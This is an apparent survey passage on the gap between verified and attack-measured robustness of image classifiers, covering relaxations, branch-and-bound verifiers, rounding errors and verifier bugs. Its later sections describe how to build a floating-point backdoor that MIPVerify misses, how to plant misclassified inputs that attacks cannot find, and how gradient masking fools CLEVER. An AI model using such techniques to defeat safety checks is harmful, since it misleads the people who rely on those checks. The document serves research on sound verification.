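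On CIFAR-10, the larger of two networks by Lai and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 81.6%. Its V is 70.6% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, 57.2% at 72/255 and 42.5% at 108/255. They report no accuracy under attack in their main comparison, so the only upper bound on R there is the clean accuracy. At 36/255, R therefore lies between 70.6% and 81.6%.

The 70.6% is not comparable with MTL-IBP's 64.41% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 allows a single pixel value to change by 36 brightness steps, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids. But changing all 3,072 values by two steps each, which the ℓ∞ limit allows, gives an ℓ2 distance of about 111/255, three times the ℓ2 limit. A proof at an ℓ2 radius of 111/255 would cover every change within the ℓ∞ limit, but V for this network is already only 42.5% at 108/255.

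## How wide is the gap for networks trained only against attacks?

The gap for a large network trained only against attacks can be almost as wide as its attack accuracy, because verifiers prove almost nothing about it. Mao and colleagues include such networks in their benchmark, with the same seven-layer design they use for certified training. They trained some against PGD and others with EDAC, a newer form of adversarial training that adds a gradient step. The values of A come from AutoAttack.

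| Dataset and radius | Clean accuracy, PGD | A, PGD | Clean accuracy, EDAC | A, EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% | 98.97% | 99.58% | 98.95% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 93.83% | 99.51% | 95.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | 89.18% | 72.42% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.71% | 35.93% | 78.95% | 42.48% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 33.16% | 46.79% | 33.16% |

The reported V is approximately zero for all ten networks, so the gap for the PGD-trained networks is about 99 points on MNIST at 0.1 and 72 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

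That zero comes from only the first ten test images. MN-BaB had 1,000 seconds for each and proved none of them robust. At 1,000 seconds each, the 9,897 MNIST images that survived AutoAttack at a radius of 0.1 would have taken about 115 days. But ten failures are weak evidence that V is near zero. A verifier that could prove a quarter of all images within the time limit would still fail on ten random ones about 6% of the time. V could therefore be well above zero, and R could be higher still.

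A alone is still enough to settle some comparisons. On MNIST at 0.3, R is at most 93.83% for the PGD-trained network, while V is 93.90% for the MTL-IBP network. The MTL-IBP network is therefore more robust by at least 0.07 points, even though nobody has proved a lower bound for the PGD-trained one. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the PGD-trained network can be at most 0.52 points more robust than the MTL-IBP network, but its clean accuracy is more than 24 points higher. At 2/255, the PGD-trained network could be anywhere from far less robust to 8 points more robust, and we can't narrow that range from the benchmark's figures.

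### Neurons that may be on or off

These networks are hard to verify mainly because so many of their ReLUs are unstable within the radius. Tjeng and colleagues counted the unstable ReLUs in two MNIST networks with the same design, CNN-A, at a radius of 0.1, and averaged the counts over test images.

| | Certified training | Training against PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly unstable ReLUs | 121 | 546 |
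| ReLUs proved always on | 1,553 | 3,383 |
| ReLUs proved always off | 3,130 | 875 |
| Wrong labels ruled out early, of nine | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| Verification time | 3.5 s | 136 s |

In the worst case, the solver would have to consider 2^546 combinations for the PGD-trained network and 2^121 for the other network. In practice it considers far fewer, but the extra unstable neurons made verification almost 40 times slower.

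The two training losses explain the difference. A verifier's bound gets looser with each unstable neuron, so a loss built from that bound falls when training pushes neurons firmly to one side of zero. Most neurons in the certified network are permanently off. The loss in adversarial training depends only on the network's scores at the altered image the attack found, so it doesn't penalize neurons that would switch at other images within the radius.

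"Possibly unstable" means that the solver could not prove a neuron stable, so some of the 546 may never switch. The time also depends on more than this count. MLP-A, whose certified training used a semidefinite verifier, has 298 possibly unstable neurons and took 312 seconds per image. The larger CNN-B has 312 possibly unstable neurons and took 46 seconds per image. The solver ruled out an average of 6.9 of the nine wrong labels for CNN-B before starting the main search, but none for MLP-A.

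Small adversarially trained networks can still have a narrow gap. For the PGD-trained CNN-A, Tjeng and colleagues found that R lies between 92.79% and 95.79%, a gap of three points. For the PGD-trained MLP-B, which has only 55 possibly unstable neurons per image, they determined whether each image could be successfully attacked. The benchmark networks of Mao and colleagues are far larger.

### The convex relaxation barrier

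Better relaxations might remove the need to split neurons into cases, which can take too long. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tested how much could be gained from relaxations that treat each neuron separately.

For an unstable neuron, the tightest such relaxation is the triangle between the ReLU and the upper line of linear relaxation. IBP, CROWN and the method of Weng and colleagues all use this triangle or a larger region, so none of them can give a better bound than the exact solution of the problem that uses the triangle for every neuron. This limit is called the convex relaxation barrier. Salman and colleagues proved that it also applies to verifiers that work with the dual problem, in which any choice of multipliers gives a valid bound.

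They computed the barrier to find out how close existing verifiers were to it. They solved two linear programs for each neuron, one for the lower limit and one for the upper, and then one more for each wrong label. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. They compared the results with those of Wong and Kolter's fast verifier, which chooses its lines by a fixed rule, and those of Tjeng and colleagues' integer-programming verifier, which had a limit of one hour per image.

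The table gives their results, converted from error rates, for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained against PGD separately for each radius. A includes the adversarial examples that the integer program found.

| ε | V, fast verifier | V, best relaxation | V, integer program | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 86.60% | 89.96% | 94.22% | 95.82% |
| 0.05 | 66.91% | 76.71% | 88.62% | 93.89% |
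| 0.1 | 28.66% | 38.41% | 65.63% | 83.75% |

The best possible relaxation closed a little over a third of the gap at the two smaller radii and less than a fifth at radius 0.1, where 45 points remained. The integer program closed 27 of those points by proving more images robust, so the relaxation accounted for at least 60% of the remaining gap. Some of the other 18 points may also come from robust images on which the solver ran out of time.

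Networks with ordinary training had even wider gaps. For the same design without adversarial training, the integer program left a gap of 28 points at 0.03, compared with 1.6 points for the PGD-trained network. Adversarial training made this small network easier to verify than ordinary training did. Certified training made it easier still, and the integer program then settled every image.

For ten images from each dataset, Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest radius at which each relaxation could prove robustness and the smallest at which PGD succeeded. For networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the PGD radius was typically 1.5 to 5 times the proved radius on MNIST and 1.5 to 2 times on CIFAR-10. An MNIST image that PGD first breaks at 0.15 might thus have a proof only up to a radius between 0.03 and 0.1, and its robustness is unknown between that radius and 0.15. With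 certified training, the ratio on MNIST was below 1.5.

The true distance lies between the two measurements, so an attack that overshoots also raises the factor between them. Overshooting probably explains only a little of the factor, because when Carlini and colleagues ran exact searches on a small network, they found that the attack's distances were on average only about a tenth too long.

Salman and colleagues note that certified training can still produce networks for which a relaxation gives accurate bounds. For a network trained without regard to verification, a tighter bound requires either splitting neurons or treating several of them together.

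### Relaxations that treat neurons together

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, treat neurons together by using products. A ReLU with input z and output y satisfies three conditions:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y·(y − z) = 0.

The last condition forces y to be either 0 or z, and the other two then select the larger. Their method introduces a new unknown for each product of two quantities and arranges these unknowns in a matrix. It requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, which means that the entries could be the averages and average products of some random quantities. The conditions then have to hold only on average, which relaxes the problem into one that a semidefinite program solver can handle.

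Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate the method with the two neurons from the earlier example, z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. We can work out the bound for that network by hand. Write E for an average. If E[y²] = E[y·z], then the average square of y − z/2 is E[z²]/4, which gives

E[y] ≤ ½·E[z] + ½·√E[z²].

Adding this up over both neurons bounds the penalty P. The terms ½·E[z1] and ½·E[z2] add up to E[x1], which is at most 1. The average squares E[z1²] and E[z2²] add up to 2·E[x1²] + 2·E[x2²], which is at most 4, so the two square-root terms contribute at most √2. The ceiling is therefore

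P ≤ 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41.

The true maximum is 2, but single-neuron relaxations cannot prove an upper bound below 3. An upper bound of 2.41 verifies the input with c = 2.5 without any splitting.

For a single ReLU, the triangle relaxation is tighter than the semidefinite one. The semidefinite relaxation's advantage appears when many neurons share inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues consider one hidden layer of m neurons with d inputs and random weights of +1 or −1. The linear bound grows in proportion to m·d, while the semidefinite bound grows no faster than m√d + d√m.

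The difference was large on a real network as well. For a PGD-trained MNIST network at a radius of 0.1, PGD found adversarial examples for 9% of the images, so A was 91%. A linear relaxation verified none of the images as robust, while the semidefinite relaxation verified 82%. This reduced the gap from 91 points to 9, so nearly all of the original gap came from the looseness of the linear relaxation.

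The method was limited to small networks, because standard solvers need memory that grows with the fourth power of the number of neurons n. For 5,000 neurons, n⁴ is about 600 trillion. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) reduced the memory to an amount proportional to n. Its algorithm works with the dual problem, so the search can stop at any point and still give a valid bound. It also never stores the large matrix, because the search needs only the matrix's products with vectors, which can be computed by running the network forwards and backwards a few times.

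The convolutional networks tested had adversarial training and no other adjustment to help a verifier. On MNIST at 0.1, V rose from the linear relaxation's 1% to 88%. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it rose from 6% to 40%. Because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the remaining gap is at most 12 points on MNIST and 60 points on CIFAR-10.

The remaining obstacle was computing time. According to Wang and colleagues, this method takes two to three hours on a graphics processor for each wrong label of each image, or about 5,400 hours for 200 images.

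### Faster splitting

Wang and colleagues ran β-CROWN on seven of the same networks, one for MNIST and six for CIFAR-10, with 200 test images each. It was about 1,000 times faster than the semidefinite method and proved more images robust on average. β-CROWN relaxes one neuron at a time, but it gets past the barrier by splitting the problem into very many cases.

A separate test measured speed on three CIFAR-10 networks from the 2020 verification competition. For each network, the task was to determine whether a perturbation within a given radius could give an image one particular wrong label, for 100 pairs of image and label, with a limit of one hour per pair. BaBSR, an earlier branch-and-bound verifier, used a general-purpose linear programming solver.

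| Network | Verifier | Average time | Average number of cases | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| Base | β-CROWN | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |
| Wide | BaBSR | 2,871 s | 813 | 49% |
| Wide | β-CROWN | 78 s | 116,913 | 2% |
| Deep | BaBSR | 2,751 s | 401 | 39% |
| Deep | β-CROWN | 5.7 s | 41 | 0% |

On the Base network, β-CROWN processed about 1,760 cases per second on a graphics processor, while BaBSR took more than two seconds per case. On the Deep network, β-CROWN also needed only a tenth as many cases as BaBSR, because it used a better rule for choosing which neuron to split. Each question concerns only one wrong label, and the radius varies from image to image, so the unanswered shares don't measure the gap between V and A.

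Faster verifiers help only up to a point, because each further split can double the number of cases. A verifier that runs a thousand times faster can complete only about ten more levels of splitting in the same time, which helps a great deal if a proof needs 20 levels but hardly at all if it needs 200.

*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) instead makes each case easier. It uses cutting planes, which are linear inequalities that hold for all values the network can actually produce but exclude some that the relaxation allows. In the two-neuron example, ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) ≤ 2 is a cutting plane. Earlier bound propagation could handle only simple conditions, such as a neuron being on or off. The paper's verifier, GCP-CROWN, accepts any cutting planes and combines them with branch and bound. It gets them from a general-purpose integer-programming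 solver, and the paper suggests that planes designed for neural networks might be stronger and faster to find.

### How much of the gap remains

The next table compares the gap for several adversarially trained networks under a loose verifier and a much tighter one. "Gap left" is the gap under the tighter verifier as a share of the gap under the loose one, using the same A for both. The last row comes from Ferrari and colleagues' tests of MN-BaB.

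| Network and radius | Images | Time limit per image | Loose V | Tight V | A | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units, MNIST, 0.03 | 10,000 | 3,600 s | 86.60% | 94.22% | 95.82% | 17% |
| Two layers of 100 units, MNIST, 0.1 | 10,000 | 3,600 s | 28.66% | 65.63% | 83.75% | 33% |
| MLP-B, MNIST, 0.1 | 10,000 | 1,200 s | 84.59% | 90.26% | 90.26% | 0% |
| Network of Raghunathan and colleagues, MNIST, 0.1 | – | – | 0% | 82% | 91% | 10% |
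| ResNet6-A, CIFAR-10, 1/255 | 100 | up to 2,000 s | 30% | 55% | 75% | 44% |

In every row, better verification removed more than half of the gap without changing the network. The rows cannot be used to rank the verifiers, because the starting points differ. The loose V for MLP-B was already close to A, while the linear relaxation in the fourth row proved nothing.

These networks are also small. The largest, ResNet6-A, has 10,340 ReLUs, and it has the largest share of its gap left and the smallest radius relative to the usual 8/255. The trend in the table is encouraging for networks of a few thousand neurons, but it gives little reason to expect the same for the networks of Mao and colleagues, where a verifier newer than most in the table proved robustness for none of ten images.

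### Running cheap verifiers first

Running the fastest verifier first, and slower ones only on the images it fails to prove robust, can save time. *Cascading Robustness Verification* tests this on two MNIST networks with 500 hidden units, using a linear relaxation followed by the semidefinite method of Raghunathan and colleagues. Neither network had adversarial training. LP-NN had certified training with a linear relaxation, and Grad-NN was trained to limit its gradient, using a semidefinite bound.

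The semidefinite method took more than five hours per image at a radius of 0.1, so the cascade saves hours on each image that the linear relaxation proves. The fraction of time saved is roughly the share of images proved this way, which was 82% for LP-NN and 42% for Grad-NN. The same cascade would save no time on the PGD-trained network of Raghunathan and colleagues, where the linear relaxation proved nothing, and would leave V at 82%.

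For Grad-NN at a radius of 0.25, the linear relaxation proved 14% of the images robust, the semidefinite method 22%, and the cascade 36%. The paper's introduction gives 48% as the upper bound on robust accuracy, but the appendix reports that PGD succeeded on 58% of the images, which would make the upper bound, A, 42%. If the appendix is right, the cascade leaves a gap of 6 points instead of 12.

The other figures also need confirmation before anyone relies on them. Since 14 and 22 add up to 36, the two verifiers cannot have proved any of the same images. The semidefinite method is tighter, so one would expect it to prove most of the images that the linear relaxation can. *Cascading Robustness Verification* explains that the semidefinite solver often fails to converge, but this would explain the lack of overlap only if the solver failed on every image that the linear relaxation proved. The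 tables also list the same V and the same running time, to a hundredth of a minute, for the semidefinite method on both networks at all four radii. Two separate experiments are unlikely to produce such a match.

The newer paper also conflicts with earlier results. At a radius of 0.1, Raghunathan and colleagues found that a linear relaxation proved only 3% of the images robust for Grad-NN, while the newer paper reports 42%. Random variation in the choice of images is unlikely to explain a difference that large, so the trained networks or the linear verifiers probably differ.

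### The largest robust models

The networks with the highest attack accuracy are far larger than any in the table above. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 RobustBench models published between 2018 and 2024.

The 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 had an average clean accuracy of 87.49% and an average A of 53.44%. The most robust, a MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, had a clean accuracy of 93.6% and an A of 75.28%, more than twice the A of the PGD-trained seven-layer network at the same radius. The 30 models for ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, had an average A of 46.69% at 4/255.

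Bunzel's main concern is clean accuracy. On average, the CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 were 7.59 points less accurate on unaltered images than networks of the same or a similar design with ordinary training. In Mao and colleagues' benchmark, MTL-IBP training lowered clean accuracy by 37 points at that radius. This difference helps explain why people continue to develop networks that nobody can verify.

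According to Bunzel, RobustBench records each model's clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack, architecture, place and year of publication, and use of extra training data. This list does not include verified accuracy, so the leaderboard provides an upper bound on R but no lower bound above zero. For its best CIFAR-10 model, these figures show only that R is between 0% and 75.28%.

The verifiers described here seem unable to give a useful lower bound for such a model. At 8/255, MN-BaB verified none of the ten images tested on a seven-layer network, and a WideResNet-94-16 has 94 layers. The semidefinite method needs two to three hours per wrong label even on much smaller networks. At that rate, the full CIFAR-10 test set would take 180,000 to 270,000 hours on a graphics processor, and longer for a larger network.

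Randomised smoothing can give lower bounds without analysing the network neuron by neuron. It adds random noise to the input and predicts from the network's outputs on many noisy copies. The bound holds with high probability, but only for this smoothed classifier, so the robust accuracy of the original network remains unknown.

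## When does a reported lower bound fail to be one?

A reported V is a lower bound on robust accuracy only if every proof behind it is valid. A proof can be invalid because computers round numbers or because the verifier has a bug, and some published figures rest on estimates rather than proofs. In each case V may be higher than R, and readers can't detect the error from the published number alone.

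### Rounding errors

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The order in which numbers are added can therefore change the computed result. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in the common 64-bit format. Computing 10^20 + 2020 − 10^20 gives 0, because the 2020 is rounded away when it is added to 10^20, while 10^20 − 10^20 + 2020 gives 2020.

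Most verifiers treat the network as if it computed with exact real numbers, so two errors are possible. The verifier's own rounding can lead to a false conclusion about the exact network. Even if the conclusion is true of the exact network, it can be false of the program that runs, because that program rounds too.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, exploited rounding in small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that they had trained to be robust and had not tampered with. They started from a test image that MIPVerify, the integer-programming verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, had proved robust, and darkened it until reducing the brightness factor by another 0.0000001 would have lost the proof. They then used the verifier to find the altered image with the smallest margin within the radius, which by construction was almost zero. They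 made random changes of at most 0.0000002 to that image, keeping those that lowered the margin, until rounding in the running network pushed the margin below zero.

They tried this on 32 images from each dataset, with five ways of computing the network's convolutions in the software library PyTorch. Of the 320 attempts, 82 produced an adversarial example for an image that MIPVerify had certified as robust. On CIFAR-10, the attack worked for 25 of the 32 images with the Winograd algorithm, which is fast but rounds more coarsely, and for 6 with another algorithm on the same graphics processor. The same proof can thus hold for one program and fail for another that uses the same weights.

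These were darkened images, though, and V counts only the original test images. A rounding error of this size can invalidate a proof only if the smallest margin within the radius is also tiny, which is probably rare among unadjusted images. For an ordinary network, rounding therefore seems unlikely to change V by much. A loose verifier also leaves some room for rounding error. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened versions, all of which MIPVerify had declared robust.

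An adversary can design a network without that slack. Jia and Rinard built one with a neuron that never switches on in exact arithmetic but comes as close as possible to doing so. The predicted label depends on whether the neuron's output exceeds 0.0000001. CROWN proved that the neuron stays off and certified the network as robust. In all five implementations, rounding errors switched the neuron on and changed the label.

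### A backdoor that the verifier misses

Zombori and colleagues went further and built a network that the verifier gets completely wrong. It has a single input x between 0 and 1, and its label depends on a neuron that should output 1 when x is below 0.5 and 0 when x is well above it. When x is below 0.5, the neuron has to add three numbers, a huge weight ω, its negative −ω and a bias of 1. The running network adds the bias last and gets

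(ω − ω) + 1 = 1.

The solver inside the verifier may add the numbers in a different order. If ω is larger than 2^53, it can then get

(1 + ω) − ω = 0.

In that case, the neuron seems to output 0 everywhere, so every input seems to have the same label. Zombori and colleagues used MIPVerify to check whether any allowed input has a different label from x = 0.75. Such an input exists, but with each of three solvers, MIPVerify reported none for all 8,500 combinations of settings tested.

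Anyone inspecting the network would notice a weight of ω = 2^54, so Zombori and colleagues replaced it with a product of smaller weights spread over 20 or 50 layers. With 50 layers, the average weight is only about 2.1. The verifier still failed more than nine times in ten for ω = 2^54, and every time for larger values.

They then used this neuron as a hidden switch in CNN-A, the MNIST network for which Tjeng and colleagues had found an exact robust accuracy of 95.62% at a radius of 0.1. The switch responds to the top left pixel, which is 0 in every MNIST image. If the pixel exceeds 0.05, the network adds one to the digit it would have predicted, with 9 becoming 0. An adversary can trigger this for any image within the radius, so R is 0%. MIPVerify still reported 95.62%, and accuracy on unaltered images stayed at 98.11%.

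Zombori and colleagues' defence is to change every weight at random by up to one part in a billion before verification. The two huge weights then no longer cancel exactly, and the difference is far larger than the bias of 1. In about half of the altered networks, the switch stays off permanently, which disables the backdoor. In the other half, the backdoor still works, but the verifier can detect it. In one such network, MIPVerify detected it for 98.3% of the test images. They offer this defence only against their own attack and expect that other attacks are possible.

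### Remedies for rounding

Jia and Rinard warn that a safety margin, such as verifying at a radius of 0.1 and claiming robustness only up to 0.09999, guarantees nothing, because the true robust radius may be much smaller than the one an unsound verifier reports. The backdoor in CNN-A needs a change of only slightly more than 0.05, so slightly reducing the claimed radius would not have helped. A margin on the scores is no safer, because a designer can multiply a score by ten million and make a rounding error look like an ordinary difference between labels.

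Outward rounding is more rigorous. The verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so the interval between them always contains the exact result. Some incomplete verifiers already do this and also allow for rounding in the network, if the network computes each neuron as a plain sum of products. A complete verifier would have to do the same in its solver and in all the calculations that prepare the problem. Jia and Rinard consider outward rounding more practical than exact arithmetic, because nobody had studied how much computation exact arithmetic would need for a whole network.

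The limits must also cover the rounding done by the program that actually runs, so the proof applies only to a particular implementation. Switching to the Winograd algorithm or to a chip with lower precision can invalidate the proof. Jia and Rinard therefore ask developers to state which implementations their proofs cover. Zombori and colleagues point out that on parallel hardware, even a single implementation may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, and a proof would have to hold for every possible order.

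Another solution is to restrict weights and neuron outputs to multiples of fixed steps. If the steps are large compared with any possible rounding error, the program can round each result back to the correct multiple, so the running network matches the exact one. This removes the problem, but Jia and Rinard note that researchers had studied robust training and verification much less for such networks than for ordinary ones.

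Checking a proof with a separate program guards against mistakes in the verifier. A checker that used exact arithmetic would reject any proof that the altered CNN-A is robust, because the exact network contains the backdoor. But it would not protect against rounding in the deployed network. Suppose the deployed software adds the bias first, so that the special neuron outputs 0 where exact arithmetic gives 1. A designer could then build a network that is robust in exact arithmetic but vulnerable when deployed. The proof would pass every check, but V would be wrong for the deployed network.

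### Bugs in verifiers

Verifiers can also be wrong because of programming mistakes, which are hard to notice when nobody knows the right answer. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from the 2023 verification competition, in a benchmark of vision transformers. The verifier Marabou reported that it had proved every instance, and no tool found a counterexample to any of them. These results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

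Their benchmark, SoundnessBench, supplies the missing answers. It consists of small networks trained to mislabel certain inputs that Zhou and colleagues chose in advance. For each of ten random inputs per network, they picked an altered copy x* near a corner of the allowed region, where every coordinate has moved by at least 98% of the radius. They also picked a wrong label w for it. The first part of the training loss is

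max(0, f_y(x*) − f_w(x*) + 0.01),

where y is the right label. This term reaches zero once the wrong label leads by 0.01, so training has no reason to increase the lead further. A larger lead would make the planted example easier for an attack to find.

The second part of the loss is adversarial training, which makes the network label the rest of the region correctly. The two parts work against each other, and training on only the newest PGD examples tended to undo earlier progress. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept the examples from the last 300 passes through the data and trained on all of them. They then attacked each network with AutoAttack and with PGD using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, and discarded every input for which an attack succeeded. That left 206 of the 260 examples planted in the 26 networks.

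On these 206 inputs, A is 100% under attacks far stronger than most papers use, while R is 0%. Tjeng and colleagues had warned that someone could train a network to look robust in this way. The planted examples are hard to find because they occupy very little space. In the two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined, the distance from a planted example to the nearest correctly labelled point averaged less than 0.001, compared with radii of 0.2 and 0.5.

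Any proof of robustness on these inputs must be false. Zhou and colleagues report percentages for each network, which correspond to the following counts.

| Verifier | False proofs | Type of network |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | Average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting the input region | 7 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting the input region | 4 | Average pooling |
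| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Tanh units, vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 | – |

The last two verifiers could not run the vision transformers, so they faced 186 of the 206 inputs.

The false proofs from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a single bug in auto_LiRPA, the library both verifiers use to compute their bounds. Average pooling replaces each small window of values with its mean, and the library computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width. For networks where it moves by a different amount, the library returned wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, although its developers suspect the connection to the commercial solver Gurobi.

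Two verifiers can make the same mistake, as α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did here, so their agreement that an image is robust is not necessarily two independent confirmations. A clean result on SoundnessBench is also limited evidence, because it rules out only bugs that these 26 small networks trigger.

### Wrong proofs in the verification competition

The yearly competition has no answer key for most of its instances, so a false proof receives the 150-point penalty only if another tool submits a valid counterexample. Otherwise, it earns the same ten points as a genuine proof. A tool that guessed "proved" would therefore lose points on average only if more than one in 16 of its guesses were refuted.

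The 2026 results for vision transformers show how this can leave doubts. In their tables, Ladner and colleagues credit a tool called ACT with proving all 200 instances, while the runner-up, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. No tool found a counterexample. The case resembles Marabou's in 2023, but ACT may simply be better at these networks. Still, other tools' results showed that ACT gave ten wrong answers on two other benchmarks, so its extra proofs are worth checking independently.

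The VNN-COMP organisers have included a version of SoundnessBench to catch false proofs that no attack would expose. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every instance that year had a counterexample, so any claim of a proof probably meant the tool had a bug. But developers who know this can hide the bug by stopping their tool from answering "proved" on the benchmark. Zhou and colleagues had mixed in ordinary inputs for this reason. The 2026 edition seems to do the same, since five tools each received credit for 14 proofs among its 60 instances.

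In that edition, α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer and NeuralSAT eight. The published table does not separate false proofs from invalid counterexamples, so we can't tell how many of the nine would have raised a reported V. Across all 24 benchmarks in the main part of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN had 3,164 answers marked correct and only that one marked wrong. Vibecheck and PyRAT, in second and third place, had none marked wrong, while NeuralSAT, in fourth, had 94. The record of the top three is reassuring, although it includes only errors that someone exposed.

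### Estimates that look like bounds

Some methods produce a number that looks like a proved radius but has no proof behind it. The best-known example is CLEVER, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* introduced in 2018. As with the Lipschitz networks described earlier, CLEVER computes the radius by dividing the margin at an image by L, here the most the margin can fall per unit of change in the image. An ordinary network has no built-in value of L, so CLEVER estimates one. It samples batches of points around the image, measures how steep the margin is at each point, and records the steepest value in each batch. It then fits an extreme value distribution to these maxima and takes the upper end of that distribution as L.

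The estimate of L can be too low if the function is steep in only a small part of the allowed region. Suppose the margin is flat except in a thousandth of the region, where it drops sharply below zero. Then 500 random samples all miss that part 61% of the time. When they do, every measured slope is zero, and no statistical fit can recover the drop from those samples. Dividing by such a low L gives a radius far too large. In an image with thousands of pixel values, the steep part can be much less than a thousandth of the region.

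In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018), Ian Goodfellow argued that an estimated lower bound should not be treated as a lower bound. CLEVER computes its estimate from sampled gradients, which are uninformative when a network masks its gradients, although the output can still change. For example, if a network first rounds each pixel to one of a few levels, its output is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. The sampled gradients are then zero, so the estimated radius is unlimited. Masking also makes gradient attacks fail, and Goodfellow concluded that CLEVER has the same weakness it was meant to overcome in those attacks.

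CLEVER's developers replied that a staircase has no finite L, so their theory does not cover it. Their paper *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) proposed replacing the rounding step with a smooth function when computing gradients. This deals with masking that the evaluator knows about. The result is still an estimate from samples, so images that pass it should not count towards V. Randomised smoothing also relies on samples, but its certificates hold with a stated probability.

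The L built into a network can be wrong. Lai and colleagues point out that two earlier types of orthogonal layer, SOC and LOT, compute their weights by repeated approximation and may not be exactly 1-Lipschitz. SOC cuts off an infinite series after a few terms, and LOT uses Newton's method, which can fail for some weights even in 64-bit arithmetic. Small errors compound across layers. If each of 20 layers had a true constant of 1.01, the network's constant could be as high as 1.22. With that constant, an image with a margin of 0.3 would have a guaranteed radius of about 44/255, whereas the formula with L = 1 gives 54/255. The layer Lai and colleagues propose avoids this source of error because it uses no repeated approximation.

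### Checking proofs against attacks

One adversarial example for an input that the verifier declared robust shows that the proof for that input is false. Researchers can look for one by attacking the inputs counted in V. Comparing only the totals is easier, and Lai and colleagues treat a higher accuracy under attack as a sign that their certificates are correct. If A is below V on the same images, with the same norm and radius, some of the proofs must be false, but A can be above V even when many of the proofs are false.

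Suppose a network labels all ten test inputs correctly, and a faulty verifier declares six of them robust.

| Inputs | Number | Count towards reported V | Survive the attack | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared robust, correctly | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Declared robust, but broken by the attack | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Unknown, robust | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Unknown, with an example the attack missed | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
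| All | 10 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

The reported verified accuracy V is 60%, but the true robust accuracy R is 50%, so V is not a lower bound. The attack broke three of the six inputs reported as verified. All four unknown inputs survived it, so A, the accuracy under attack, is 70% and the totals look consistent. Comparing the verifier's and the attack's verdicts on each input would reveal the problem.

The same can happen on a full test set. For the larger CIFAR-10 network of Lai and colleagues, V at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 is 11 points below clean accuracy, so A stays at or above V if the attack breaks no more than 1,100 of the 10,000 test images. In principle, all 1,100 could be images with a certificate. There is no evidence of this, and a gross error in the certificates might well have pushed A below V. Comparing the totals can therefore catch a large failure but cannot confirm that individual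 certificates are correct.

Checking input by input is much stricter, but it catches a false proof only if the attack succeeds on that input. Every false proof that Zhou and colleagues found would have passed such a check with AutoAttack, because they had kept only inputs on which AutoAttack failed. The attack should also differ from any that the verifier uses. If the verifier runs PGD before attempting each proof, as MN-BaB does, repeating the same PGD on the proved inputs will find nothing, even if the proofs are wrong.

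If the check finds a broken "proved" input, removing that input from V is not enough, because the other proofs came from the same program and may share the fault. V becomes usable as a lower bound again only once someone has found and fixed the fault and rerun the verifier on every input the fault could have affected.

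## How have papers blurred the two numbers?

A sound verifier and a valid attack give two true bounds, but a paper can still misdescribe them. Some papers present A, the accuracy after an attack, as the robust accuracy R. Others use one name for different quantities, call images not robust when they only lack a proof of robustness, or compare bounds for different networks or different kinds of alteration. Most of these papers also give the correct figures somewhere, so a careful reader can usually correct the mistake.

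### Attack results presented as robustness

A paper that presents A as the network's robustness claims too much, especially if the attack was weak. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. The defences came without proofs and were said to withstand an attacker who knows the whole network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the gradient gave an attack no useful direction to follow. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

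The table gives some of the claimed figures and the accuracy under the new attacks. On CIFAR-10, the radius was 0.031, or about 8/255.

| Defence | Dataset | Claimed | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations, strongest version | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
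| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

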